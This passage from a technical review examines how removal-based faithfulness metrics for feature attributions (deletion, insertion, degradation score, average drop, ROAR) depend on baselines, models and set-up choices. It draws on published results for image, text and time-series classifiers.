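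With very small steps, the problem is that slight changes to pixel values can sharply change a network's confidence for reasons that have little to do with the picture's content. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently in RISE for this reason. The same effect can distort a deletion score when the attribution is a speckled gradient map, because the top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image.

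The stopping point can greatly change how two maps compare. If the example stops after two features, the mean drops are 0.37 and 0.13, so map A's score is nearly three times map B's instead of 1.4 times. Samek and colleagues stopped early because they considered the order of the irrelevant regions unimportant. That is a fair reason, but a gap measured over the first 15 per cent of an image can't be compared with one measured over all of it.

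The output can be a probability or the raw score that the network computes before converting its scores into probabilities. A large fall in the raw score may barely change the probability. With two classes and the other class's raw score fixed at 0, a fall from 8 to 4 in the explained class's raw score lowers its probability only from 0.9997 to 0.98, while a further fall from 4 to 0 lowers it to 0.5. Removing a feature that was evidence for another class can also raise the probability of the explained class without changing its raw score.

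Researchers usually track the predicted class, so the test images need no labels. Tracking the true class instead causes problems whenever the model is wrong. In the photograph of sheep that ResNet50 partly took for a cow, a faithful map for "cow" highlights the black sheep. The fall in the probability of "sheep" would not measure how well that map explains the probability of "cow".

The last choice is the order of removal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, describe what a faithful map should produce. With the most relevant features first, the output falls steeply and then levels off. With the least relevant first, it stays level and falls sharply towards the end. Some replacement values lower the output wherever anyone puts them, which makes every map look good when the most relevant features go first. The degradation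 score corrects for this by subtracting one curve from the other:

DS is the output after removing the i least relevant features minus the output after removing the i most relevant features, averaged over i from 1 to m.

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a random order should score about zero. In the worked example, map A gets 0.2 and map B gets −0.2.

Two papers that scored some of the same methods show how much such details can matter. Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.122 for LIME on ResNet50, the second best of four methods. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reported 0.186, the worst of eleven. RISE's insertion score was 0.727 in the Petsiuk paper and 0.554 in the later one. The later paper used 1,000 images, took its networks from a different software library and started insertion from a black canvas instead of a blurred one. We can't tell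 from the published numbers how much each difference contributed. A score copied from another paper into a comparison table is therefore close to worthless, even when the metric, network and data set have the same names.

### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux were introducing a method of their own, HSIC. It blacks out random cells of a 7-by-7 grid laid over the image and measures how strongly the output depends, statistically, on whether each cell is visible. They found that it beat RISE on deletion and lost to RISE on insertion, on every network they tried:

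| Network | Deletion, HSIC | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, HSIC | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.481 | 0.554 |
| VGG16 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
| EfficientNet | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.366 | 0.439 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.392 | 0.443 |

Novello and colleagues explain this by the shape of the maps. Deletion starts from the intact photograph, and a map scores better the sooner its removals make the output collapse, so maps that pick out the key region sharply do well. Insertion starts from nothing, and a diffuse map helps the network recognise the object by also bringing in secondary evidence from around it. RISE's maps are visibly more diffuse than HSIC's.

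Comparing HSIC with RISE can't isolate the effect of resolution, because the two methods differ in other ways too. A second test provides much better evidence because it varied only the grid size within HSIC, on MobileNetV2, and averaged 27 runs. Going from a 6-by-6 grid to a 10-by-10 grid, which makes the map sharper, improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. An author can therefore improve either score by changing the grid size.

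The gradient methods in the same comparison fit the pattern. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score on EfficientNet, 0.078, but its insertion score was 0.248, far below RISE's 0.439. SmoothGrad did the same on MobileNetV2. Their maps are the most finely speckled, although scattered pixels may also disrupt the network for the reason given above.

A toy model from Edin and colleagues suggests why the trade-off arises even though these scores depend only on the order of the features. The model outputs 0.7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is present. To make the output fall quickly as features are removed, a ranking has to put features 1 and 2 together at the top, since removing only one of them changes nothing. To make the output recover quickly as features are added back, a ranking should put one feature from each pair at the top. The ranking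 1, 2, 3, 4 has the best possible comprehensiveness, 0.6, and a sufficiency of 0.4. The ranking 1, 3, 2, 4 has the best possible sufficiency, 0.325, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.425. No ranking of these four features is best on both. Photographs are full of duplicated evidence, such as two eyes, four legs or a flock of sheep, so a map that concentrates on one kind of evidence will tend to do better on comprehensiveness, while a map that samples several kinds will tend to do better on sufficiency.

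The pattern does not always hold. When Novello and colleagues explained the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC came last of three methods on deletion (0.088, against 0.074 for a version of RISE) and first on insertion (0.658, against 0.634).

They prefer deletion, arguing that it tests the model on images close to the original, while insertion starts far from it. The argument has some merit, since most of a deletion score comes from the first few removals. But deletion is also the metric on which their method won the main comparison. Sharper and blurrier methods have an advantage on different metrics, so a reader should look for both scores in a paper.

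### An average can hide a whole class

Averaging over inputs can hide a bigger failure. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five attribution methods on networks that classify time series (sequences of measurements such as sensor readings), using four public data sets and two network designs. They removed 2 per cent of the time points at each step until half were gone. They tried six ways of replacing each removed point, including zero, random noise and the average of the points just before it, and also tried a range of constants from −2 to 2.

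On the two-class data set FordB, the three better methods (integrated gradients, occlusion and a variant of SHAP) had clearly positive degradation scores for inputs in class 1. For inputs in class 0, the scores clustered around zero, so removing the most relevant points first had about the same effect as removing the least relevant points first.

To measure the gap, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class averages, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. They sampled 300 inputs from each class where the data allowed and set the weight to 1. With two classes of equal size, the adjusted score is then the lower of the two class averages. On FordA, for example, occlusion with zeros as the replacement had an average score of 0.205, the best of the six replacements, but an adjusted score of −0.001. One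 class must therefore have averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero.

They attribute this to the classifier having learned to associate certain values with certain classes. If the network associates a stretch of zeros with class 0, then overwriting the important points of a class-0 input with zeros reinforces the prediction, and even a perfect attribution would score nothing. The results with different replacement constants support this explanation. On FordA and FordB, a value of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, while negative values generally gave negative scores, so the result depended on which way the replacement pushed the prediction.

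The low class-0 scores more likely come from the removal than from the attribution maps. They were near zero for several quite different attribution methods, and it would be odd for all of those methods to fail on the same class. The attributions may still be worse for class 0, in which case the low scores would be accurate. The penalty can't distinguish between these explanations.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four data sets and two networks. They also warn that averaging over every pair of classes may understate the problem when there are seven classes, as in one of their data sets. Still, breaking down a computed score by class takes little extra work, and it matters most when the classes are unbalanced. In the Wafer data set, 89 per cent of the test examples belong to one class, so a reader could learn almost nothing about the other class from an average over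 the whole test set.

### Comparing scores across models

Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that their scores were better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, and thought this intuitive because ResNet50 is the better classifier. This was true for insertion, but all four methods had worse deletion scores on ResNet50. RISE, for instance, scored 0.108 on ResNet50 and 0.098 on VGG16, where lower is better. A network that stays confident on a partly visible image has more area under both curves, regardless of the map's quality.

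Edin and colleagues show how much a model alone can affect the score. They take four small models that each use four features and output 1.0 when all the features are present, and calculate the best scores any ranking could get.

| Model | Best comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Best sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.90 | 0.35 |
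| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.925 | 0.65 |

In the first two models the correct attribution is known, because it is each feature's weight. A perfect attribution scores 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second, only because the second model relies heavily on a single feature. A measure of whether the attribution is faithful should not depend on how few features the model relies on, even though relying on few may be a good quality in a model.

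The same thing happens with real text classifiers. On one data set, the highest comprehensiveness that any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compared such scores across models. Some did so to argue that a particular training method makes models easier to interpret.

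Their remedy is to rescale each score between its limits:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

A perfect attribution for either of the linear models now has a comprehensiveness of 1. The highest and lowest possible scores differ for every input, and finding them exactly means trying every order of removal, which is practical only for very short texts. For longer texts, they estimate these limits by running Zhou and Shah's beam search twice, once for each limit. Keeping five candidate rankings at each step was enough for most of their data sets, but one collection of news articles needed 1,000.

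In their experiments with twelve language models and five data sets, normalising could change which model appeared to have the most faithful attributions. It can't change the order of the methods for a single input and a single model, because it only rescales the scores. It can change their order when scores are averaged over inputs, because an input with a narrow range between its lowest and highest possible scores then counts as much as one with a wide range. This is a problem when the range is close to zero, because the order of removal then hardly affects the model's output, and dividing by the range turns a trivial difference into a large one.

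### Scores that depend on how much text remains

For language models, some researchers remove words at random instead of outright. Zhao and Shan proposed this in 2024 to avoid feeding the model badly mutilated sentences. Their metrics, Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness), scale each word's attribution to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. A word with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of being kept under Soft-NS and of being removed under Soft-NC. Each metric then compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after the change.

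This favors methods that give high attributions to everything, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Such methods keep more words, and a model with more words left will behave more like it did before. They tested the metrics on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model. Random attributions kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. On Soft-NS, random attributions scored 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089, and only one method beat random attributions.

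The exception was Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which scored 0.138 and kept 62 words. They could have reported that as a win. Instead they corrected the metric. They raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the attributions average a target value π:

1/m · Σ sᵢ^α = π, where sᵢ is the attribution of word i and m is the number of words.

Every method now keeps the same expected share of the words. The score is the area under the curve produced by repeating the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

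The correction works for sufficiency. Random attributions fell to last place on average for both language models tested, and Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine. The results are less reassuring for comprehensiveness, where random attributions still beat several real methods on average and, on one of the two models, had the best score on a set of film-review sentences. Most methods beat random only once the target share passed about one half. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or the attributions rank the wrong words highest.

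Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them it drops to fourth when the question-answering data set BoolQ is left out. The comprehensiveness measure, corrected Soft-NC, can exceed 1, and scores on BoolQ ran as high as 2.4, several times those on the other data sets. Averaging over data sets with such different ranges repeats the mistake that Edin and colleagues found in comparisons across models.

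### Keeping only the highlighted region

Heat maps of the Grad-CAM family usually come with average drop and a companion measure, increase in confidence. For both, researchers mask the photograph with the map once, instead of removing pixels step by step. If y is the network's confidence in the class on the full image and o its confidence on the masked image, then for each image

average drop = 100 · max(0, y − o) / y,

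increase in confidence = 100 if o > y, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers then average both over a set of images. Masking takes one extra run of the network per image, while a deletion curve takes dozens or hundreds.

Fake-CAM, the map that leaves out only one corner pixel, gets a misleadingly good score on increase in confidence as well as on average drop. It reached 45.5 per cent on the VGG-16 network, compared with 24.8 for Score-CAM, the best genuine method. Blacking out one corner pixel slightly raises or lowers the confidence, and any rise, however small, counts as a full success, so Fake-CAM scores close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

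Poppi and colleagues' results show two exceptions to their claim that Fake-CAM beats every genuine method on both metrics for all six networks. Score-CAM had a higher increase in confidence on ResNet-101 (47.9 per cent against Fake-CAM's 44.0) and on ResNeXt-101 (47.7 against 42.4). Even so, the metric can't show that a map explains anything, because an empty explanation beats all the real ones on four of the six networks and comes close on the other two.

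The combined score they proposed instead, average DCC, has this formula:

ADCC = 3 / [ 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) ],

with every quantity expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. Coherency is the correlation between the maps for the original and the masked image, and complexity is the map's total brightness as a share of the maximum. Score-CAM on VGG-16 had a coherency of 0.938, a complexity of 0.203 and an average drop of 0.261, which gives 0.817.

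Only the complexity term penalises Fake-CAM. Its coherency is a perfect 1, because a map that ignores the image can't change when the image does. A smaller fake could therefore score well. A bright disc in the centre of every picture, for example, would be perfectly coherent and not very complex, and it would often cover the object, since people tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) confirms that uninformative maps can do well on complexity and average drop at the same time.

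*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) uses ADCC together with average drop in deletion, which hides the highlighted region and records how far the confidence falls. This is similar to deletion, but it hides the whole region at once instead of gradually, so it too rewards maps that highlight almost everything. Hiding everything that Fake-CAM highlights leaves a single pixel, so the confidence would collapse and Fake-CAM would again score almost perfectly. The measure is useful only alongside one that penalises large maps.

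Average gain, a measure introduced with the method Opti-CAM, fixes the increase in confidence more directly. It measures how much the confidence rises on the masked image, not just whether it rises. *JAFAR* (2025), which proposes a way to sharpen a network's internal feature maps, reports it alongside average drop and ADCC. Fake-CAM should score close to zero on average gain, because erasing one pixel barely raises the confidence. For each image, though, Opti-CAM searches for the map that makes the network most confident in the masked version, so its own average gain is weak evidence that its maps are faithful.

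## Choose what replaces a removed feature

The baseline that replaces a removed feature can decide which attribution method scores best. Deleting a word still leaves a sentence, but a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, and many models for tables need a number in every column. The replacement values therefore affect the model's output, which is used to score the attribution method.

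In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm. ResNet-50 then classified the picture as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were removed. Black squares make a photograph look a little like a crossword. They call this effect of the blacked-out patches on the prediction missingness bias. When they blacked out a random half of each picture in a large set, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter of a picture removed, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained.

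The same thing happens in medical imaging. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. A deletion score would reward an attribution for ranking those irrelevant parts first.

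### The usual baselines

| Baseline | What replaces the feature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or black | The number 0, or black pixels | Zero may have a meaning of its own |
| Mean or median | The average colour of the data set or of the picture | Changes nothing where the feature already has that value |
| Random colour or noise | Values drawn at random | The score varies from draw to draw |
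| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | Leaves the coarse shapes in place |
| Shuffled pixels | Pixels from elsewhere in the picture | Keeps the picture's colours |
| Another picture | The same region of a random training image | Can bring in evidence for a different class |
| Inpainting | Content painted to fit the surroundings | Can restore the evidence it replaces |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates the problem with replacing a removed feature with zero, using a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Setting a patient's blood sugar to 0 gives the model a fatally low reading instead of removing the information.

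The article is about integrated gradients, which cannot highlight pixels that already match the baseline colour. A removal score has the same limitation, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing. On a black baseline, a correct map of a black object therefore gains little from ranking that object first. Replacing each pixel with the most distant colour available avoids this problem, but the article rejects the result as a picture of "nothing" because it is close to a photographic negative and still contains much of the original.

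Even a baseline of "zero" is ambiguous. Zero means black in the original pixel values, but the software usually subtracts the average colour before passing an image to the network, and zero then means average grey. Two papers can therefore both report a zero baseline when the removed pixels were black in one and grey in the other.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion because it reduces the sharp outlines around inserted pixels, which a classifier can mistake for a balloon. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them. A good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail, so blurring an important region would barely lower the output.

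Both reasons are sensible. The paper also mentions that the blurred canvas raised every method's insertion score. This doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, since a blurred photograph already contains some of the information the model needs to classify it. Because the two metrics use different baselines, a disagreement between them may come from the baseline as well as from the direction of the test.

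### One linear model, two best attributions

The choice matters even for a simple model. For f = 4a + b at a = 0.5 and b = 3, the gradient is (4, 1), which ranks a first, but gradient times input is (2, 3), which ranks b first.

| Baseline for (a, b) | Ranking | Outputs as features go | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient: a, b | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 |
| (0, 0) | Gradient times input: b, a | 5, 2, 0 | 2.25 |
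| (0, 2.5) | Gradient: a, b | 5, 3, 2.5 | 3.375 |
| (0, 2.5) | Gradient times input: b, a | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.125 |

If we replace removed features with zeros, removing a lowers the output by 2 and removing b lowers it by 3, so gradient times input has the better order. Suppose we instead use the data set's averages, which are 0 for a and 2.5 for b. Removing a still lowers the output by 2, but removing b lowers it by only 0.5, so the plain gradient has the better order. Both baselines are valid. The order changes because b contributes more to the output than a when compared with an input of zeros, but less when compared with an average input.

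For any linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing xᵢ with the baseline value x′ᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Integrated gradients computes exactly this for a linear model when its baseline is x′. If the metric uses the same baseline, integrated gradients always gets the best possible score on a linear model.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) gives two general results for linear models. One is that, with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the lowest deletion score. Removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, and the feature stays removed. With d features, the first one removed therefore lowers the output at all d steps, the second at d − 1 steps, and so on. The score is lowest when the features with the largest wᵢxᵢ are removed first, and all four methods rank features by that product.

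The second result uses a baseline that adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to each removed feature. Picard and colleagues make a sign error when they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have the lowest deletion score under this baseline. The noise averages ½, so adding it to feature i changes the output by +wᵢ/2 on average, which raises the output most for features with the largest positive weights. In the example, adding noise to a raises the average output from 5 to 7, while adding it to b raises it only to 5.5. Removing the features with the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. The same error affects their corollary for insertion.

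Subtracting the noise would make the result true as stated. Noise centred on zero would leave a linear model's average output unchanged, so every method would tie. The broader point still holds with this correction. With this kind of noise, the best order depends only on the weights, but when zeros replace the removed features, it depends on both the weights and the input values, so no single ranking is best for both.

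### How far real rankings move

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion test. They tried 11 baselines for replacing removed pixels: zeros, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the mean colour of the data set, the mean colour of the picture, the median colour, pixels shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area, and two that scramble the picture's spatial frequencies. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline.

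The insertion ranking changed much less between baselines, but their explanation for this is not reassuring. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the baseline, so whichever baseline is used, it favours maps that move away from that strange image in the fewest steps. To check, they measured how far each altered image lay from its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The steps that supply 80 per cent of the insertion score used mostly images far from the training data, while those that supply 80 per cent of the deletion score used mostly images close to it.

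This supports the argument of Novello and colleagues that deletion tests a model on inputs closer to its normal ones. But deletion's ranking depends on the baseline, and the alternative, insertion, runs mostly on images the network has never learned to handle. Using a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them as a set, did not help. Over nine baselines, its deletion ranking was as unreliable as ResNet50's, and its insertion ranking was less steady.

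In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how much the ranking of attribution methods changes with the set-up. They combined five baselines, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 set-ups, and ranked six attribution methods and a random order in each, using 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23.

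In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients ranked best when the tester removed the most relevant patches first and filled the gaps from random training photographs. It ranked worst when the tester filled them with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The two results swapped when the tester removed the least relevant patches first. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could search for the set-up that favours it. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates this kind of search on several data sets, using harmless-looking changes in settings, and proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

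The rankings do not always move much. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5 per cent from 116 test scans. Their "black" and "white" were values far outside the range of any real scan. The third baseline was the lowest intensity in each scan, and the fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore a patch altogether. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

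| Attribution method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR-L1 | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| GMAR-L2 | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

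Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but their table supports a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, take the top two places in every column, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, comes last among the real methods. The top two swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The GMAR figures for attention masking are also uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 0.445 and 0.447 for what appears to be the same test. Those values would put GMAR behind HiResCAM.

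The choice of replacement has a much larger effect on whether the test can distinguish good maps from bad ones. With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and three of the six methods do no better than random. Their scores of about 0.35 are close to what guessing among three classes would give, which suggests that a few black patches were enough to make the network's output useless. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176, so a reader who saw only the black-patch results might conclude that all six methods are nearly worthless.

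### Scoring the baseline with a random order

The random row also helps judge the replacement itself. Blücher and colleagues use the area under the random-order curve for this before they score any attribution method. If the output collapses when random patches are replaced, the replacement is probably disrupting the model, whereas a stable output means the model can still use the patches that remain.

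The choice of baseline affected this measure more than any other factor tested. It moved the area by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. Diffusion inpainting had the largest area. Patches from random training photographs did badly, even though they are real, because they give the network conflicting evidence for a second class.

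The same grey patches also quickly lowered the confidence of one of the two versions of ResNet50, while the other stayed confident even when grey covered most of the picture. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to a training procedure that had taught that version to ignore plain patches. Whether a baseline is neutral depends on the model, so people cannot tell by looking at the baseline.

But a high random curve is not enough to show that a baseline is good, because a baseline that left the image unchanged would have the highest curve. Picard and colleagues therefore say a baseline should both remove the information in a region and keep the altered image close to the model's training distribution. They found that the standard baselines that removed more information also moved the image further from that distribution.

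### Painting in something plausible

Inpainting is the obvious way to keep the altered image realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) bases a metric on it. The metric selects the 10 to 50 per cent of patches that an attribution ranks highest and uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill them with the classifier's second-ranked class for the image. The attribution gets credit only if the classifier switches to that class, and not to another such as "jigsaw puzzle".

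Metrics that delete, blur or average pixels ranked SmoothGrad first on all the convolutional networks, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, scored best on the new metric. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had done well because it highlights scattered pixels, and changing those breaks up the picture regardless of what they show. Their metric also separated real attributions from random ones more clearly than the older metrics did.

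Their user study is weaker evidence. Their ranking of methods agreed with people's preferences better than the older rankings did, but that shows only plausibility. The metric also weights each success using the attribution method's own map of the repainted picture, so the score depends partly on the method under test being right about a second image. The metric works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, and only when no more than half the picture is repainted, because beyond that the generator often adds a new object.

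Picard and colleagues raise a deeper objection, using the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first. When that snow is removed, an inpainting program will fill the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene, so the output stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. If a map ranks the animal first, the program may paint snow over the animal and strengthen the prediction. Inpainting works best when the model doesn't rely on the background, but whether it does is one of the things an attribution is supposed to reveal.

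In one example, a diffusion model reconstructed almost the same picture from two very different masks, one scattered at random and the other more structured, so deletion scores would barely distinguish the two corresponding maps. The language model BERT caused the same problem in text when it restored a missing word from its neighbours. Any replacement that respects the correlations between features can restore the information the tester meant to remove.

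### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A tester doesn't need to replace removed features if the model is a transformer. A vision transformer handles each image patch as a separate token, together with its position, so the tester can drop the tokens for the removed region or stop the other tokens from attending to them.

Jain and colleagues compared this with blacking out patches on ResNet-50. The transformer kept its original prediction even when large parts of the picture were missing, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes the same argument, using examples of masked pictures that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

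Their test of LIME is more informative about removal scores. They took four sets of LIME-style maps for each network: its own, those of an identical network trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random ones. Then they removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, all four sets changed it at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish the network's own maps from random ones. On the transformer, the network's own maps changed the prediction most often, those of the retrained network came second, and the other two sets had little effect.

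Convolutional networks have no tokens to drop, so a study that covers both them and transformers has to remove features in two different ways, which makes its scores hard to compare across the two. Dropping tokens also doesn't make the input normal for a transformer trained only on whole pictures. Blücher and colleagues did find that, on a vision transformer, diffusion inpainting and dropping patches affected the output and the internal activations in similar ways. This is encouraging because two such different methods are unlikely to share the same artefacts, though both could still miss the snow problem if they leave enough snow elsewhere in the picture.

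Other models with built-in support for missing features can still have missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a tree-based model for tables that accepts missing values directly. On two medical data sets, using that option caused more missingness bias than filling in the mean.

They propose a repair that needs only the model's outputs. If z is the vector of raw class scores, they replace it with

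Wz + b,

and choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the original prediction for the intact one. This is far cheaper than retraining or fine-tuning the model on altered inputs, and it often reduced the bias more than architectural changes such as attention masking did.

The correction can undo a general drift towards "healthy". But it uses only the class scores, so it cannot distinguish a scan that now looks healthy because of the black patches from one that looks healthy because the tumour has gone. It is also trained to restore the original prediction in both cases. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores on corrected models. This is weak evidence that the attributions improved, because a model trained to keep its prediction when features are missing will tend to have better sufficiency anyway. The attributions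 also describe the corrected model and may not hold for the original.

### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher and colleagues prefer to change the score rather than the baseline. Like the degradation score, their symmetric relevance gain is the difference between the areas under the two removal curves.

They combine the two scores because the baseline limits how far each can move from the random curve. Suppose the output is a probability and the area under the random curve is R. Removing the most relevant patches first can lower the area by at most R, and removing the least relevant first can raise it by at most 1 − R. If the baseline makes the output fall quickly, R is small, which leaves little room to distinguish methods by the most-relevant-first score. A baseline that lowers the output slowly restricts the least-relevant-first score in the same way. The two limits add to 1, so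 the combined score has the same maximum for every baseline.

The experiments fit this account. As R rose across the 40 set-ups, the methods' most-relevant-first curves moved further apart (correlation 0.88) and their least-relevant-first curves moved closer together (−0.92). The combined score produced only 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for its two component scores, and most of the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across set-ups fell from 0.011 and 0.013 with the component scores to 0.0005 with the combined score.

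Shapley values still scored higher when they used the same baseline as the metric. They scored 0.47 on a combined score when both used a simple inpainting program, and 0.40 when the Shapley values were computed with the mean colour instead. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best gradient-based method, scored 0.35. Sharing a baseline with the metric therefore accounted for about 0.07 of the Shapley values' 0.12 lead, and they would have come first without it.

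Other researchers have also used the score. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) uses it to compare many versions of several methods on three convolutional networks, and calls it more reliable than either half alone. The paper computes the score with a single baseline, the mean colour of each picture.

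Rankings based on a single baseline can be unreliable even with the combined score. When Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines on a version of ResNet50, its rankings were as unstable as those of deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from the original results to the lack of baselines that remove a lot of information in the original tests. Comparing 12 methods instead of 6 may also have contributed, since a longer ranking can change in many more ways.

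The linear example gives another reason to expect instability, because changing the baseline reverses which method scores higher. With zeros as the baseline, gradient times input has a combined score of 0.5 and the gradient has −0.5. With the averages as the baseline, gradient times input has −0.75 and the gradient has 0.75. Subtracting one curve from the other corrects for a baseline that lowers every output, but the two baselines still define importance differently.

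### Computing a baseline from the model

Picard and colleagues suggest deriving the blank image from the model itself. When they gave a version of ResNet50 images made entirely of common baselines, it often assigned them to a class with high confidence, so those baselines did not work as blanks for that network. Their alternative starts with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the training images. An optimiser then rearranges the frequencies until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The resulting image looks like abstract texture and differs for every network.

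It does not depend on the picture under test, so it cannot repaint the snow. In their measurements, it removed information more effectively than the standard baselines while staying closer to the training data. They designed it to have these two properties, but the comparison does not show whether deletion scores computed with it rank correct attributions above incorrect ones.

As the paper acknowledges, the optimiser may not find the best image because the problem has many local solutions. The procedure makes the whole image neutral, but a removal score inserts pieces of it into a photograph, and nothing ensures that a patch of texture surrounded by sheep will also produce zero activation. Each network also gets its own baseline, so a difference in scores between two networks may reflect the baselines instead of the attributions.

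## Handle inputs the model never saw in training

A removal score can't show whether the output fell because the attribution found the right evidence or because the damaged input was unlike anything the model saw in training. A small fall is also ambiguous, since the attribution may have missed the evidence or the model may behave erratically on damaged inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. They were less worried about linear and logistic models, which are too simple for a missing feature to cause strange interactions.

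The effect can be very large in deep networks. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way classified damaged test photographs with 63.53 per cent accuracy. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, but the original network couldn't use it. Insertion is more exposed to this problem than deletion, since most of its score comes from images far from the training data.

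### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues turned this experiment into a test of attributions called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the data set with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent replaced.
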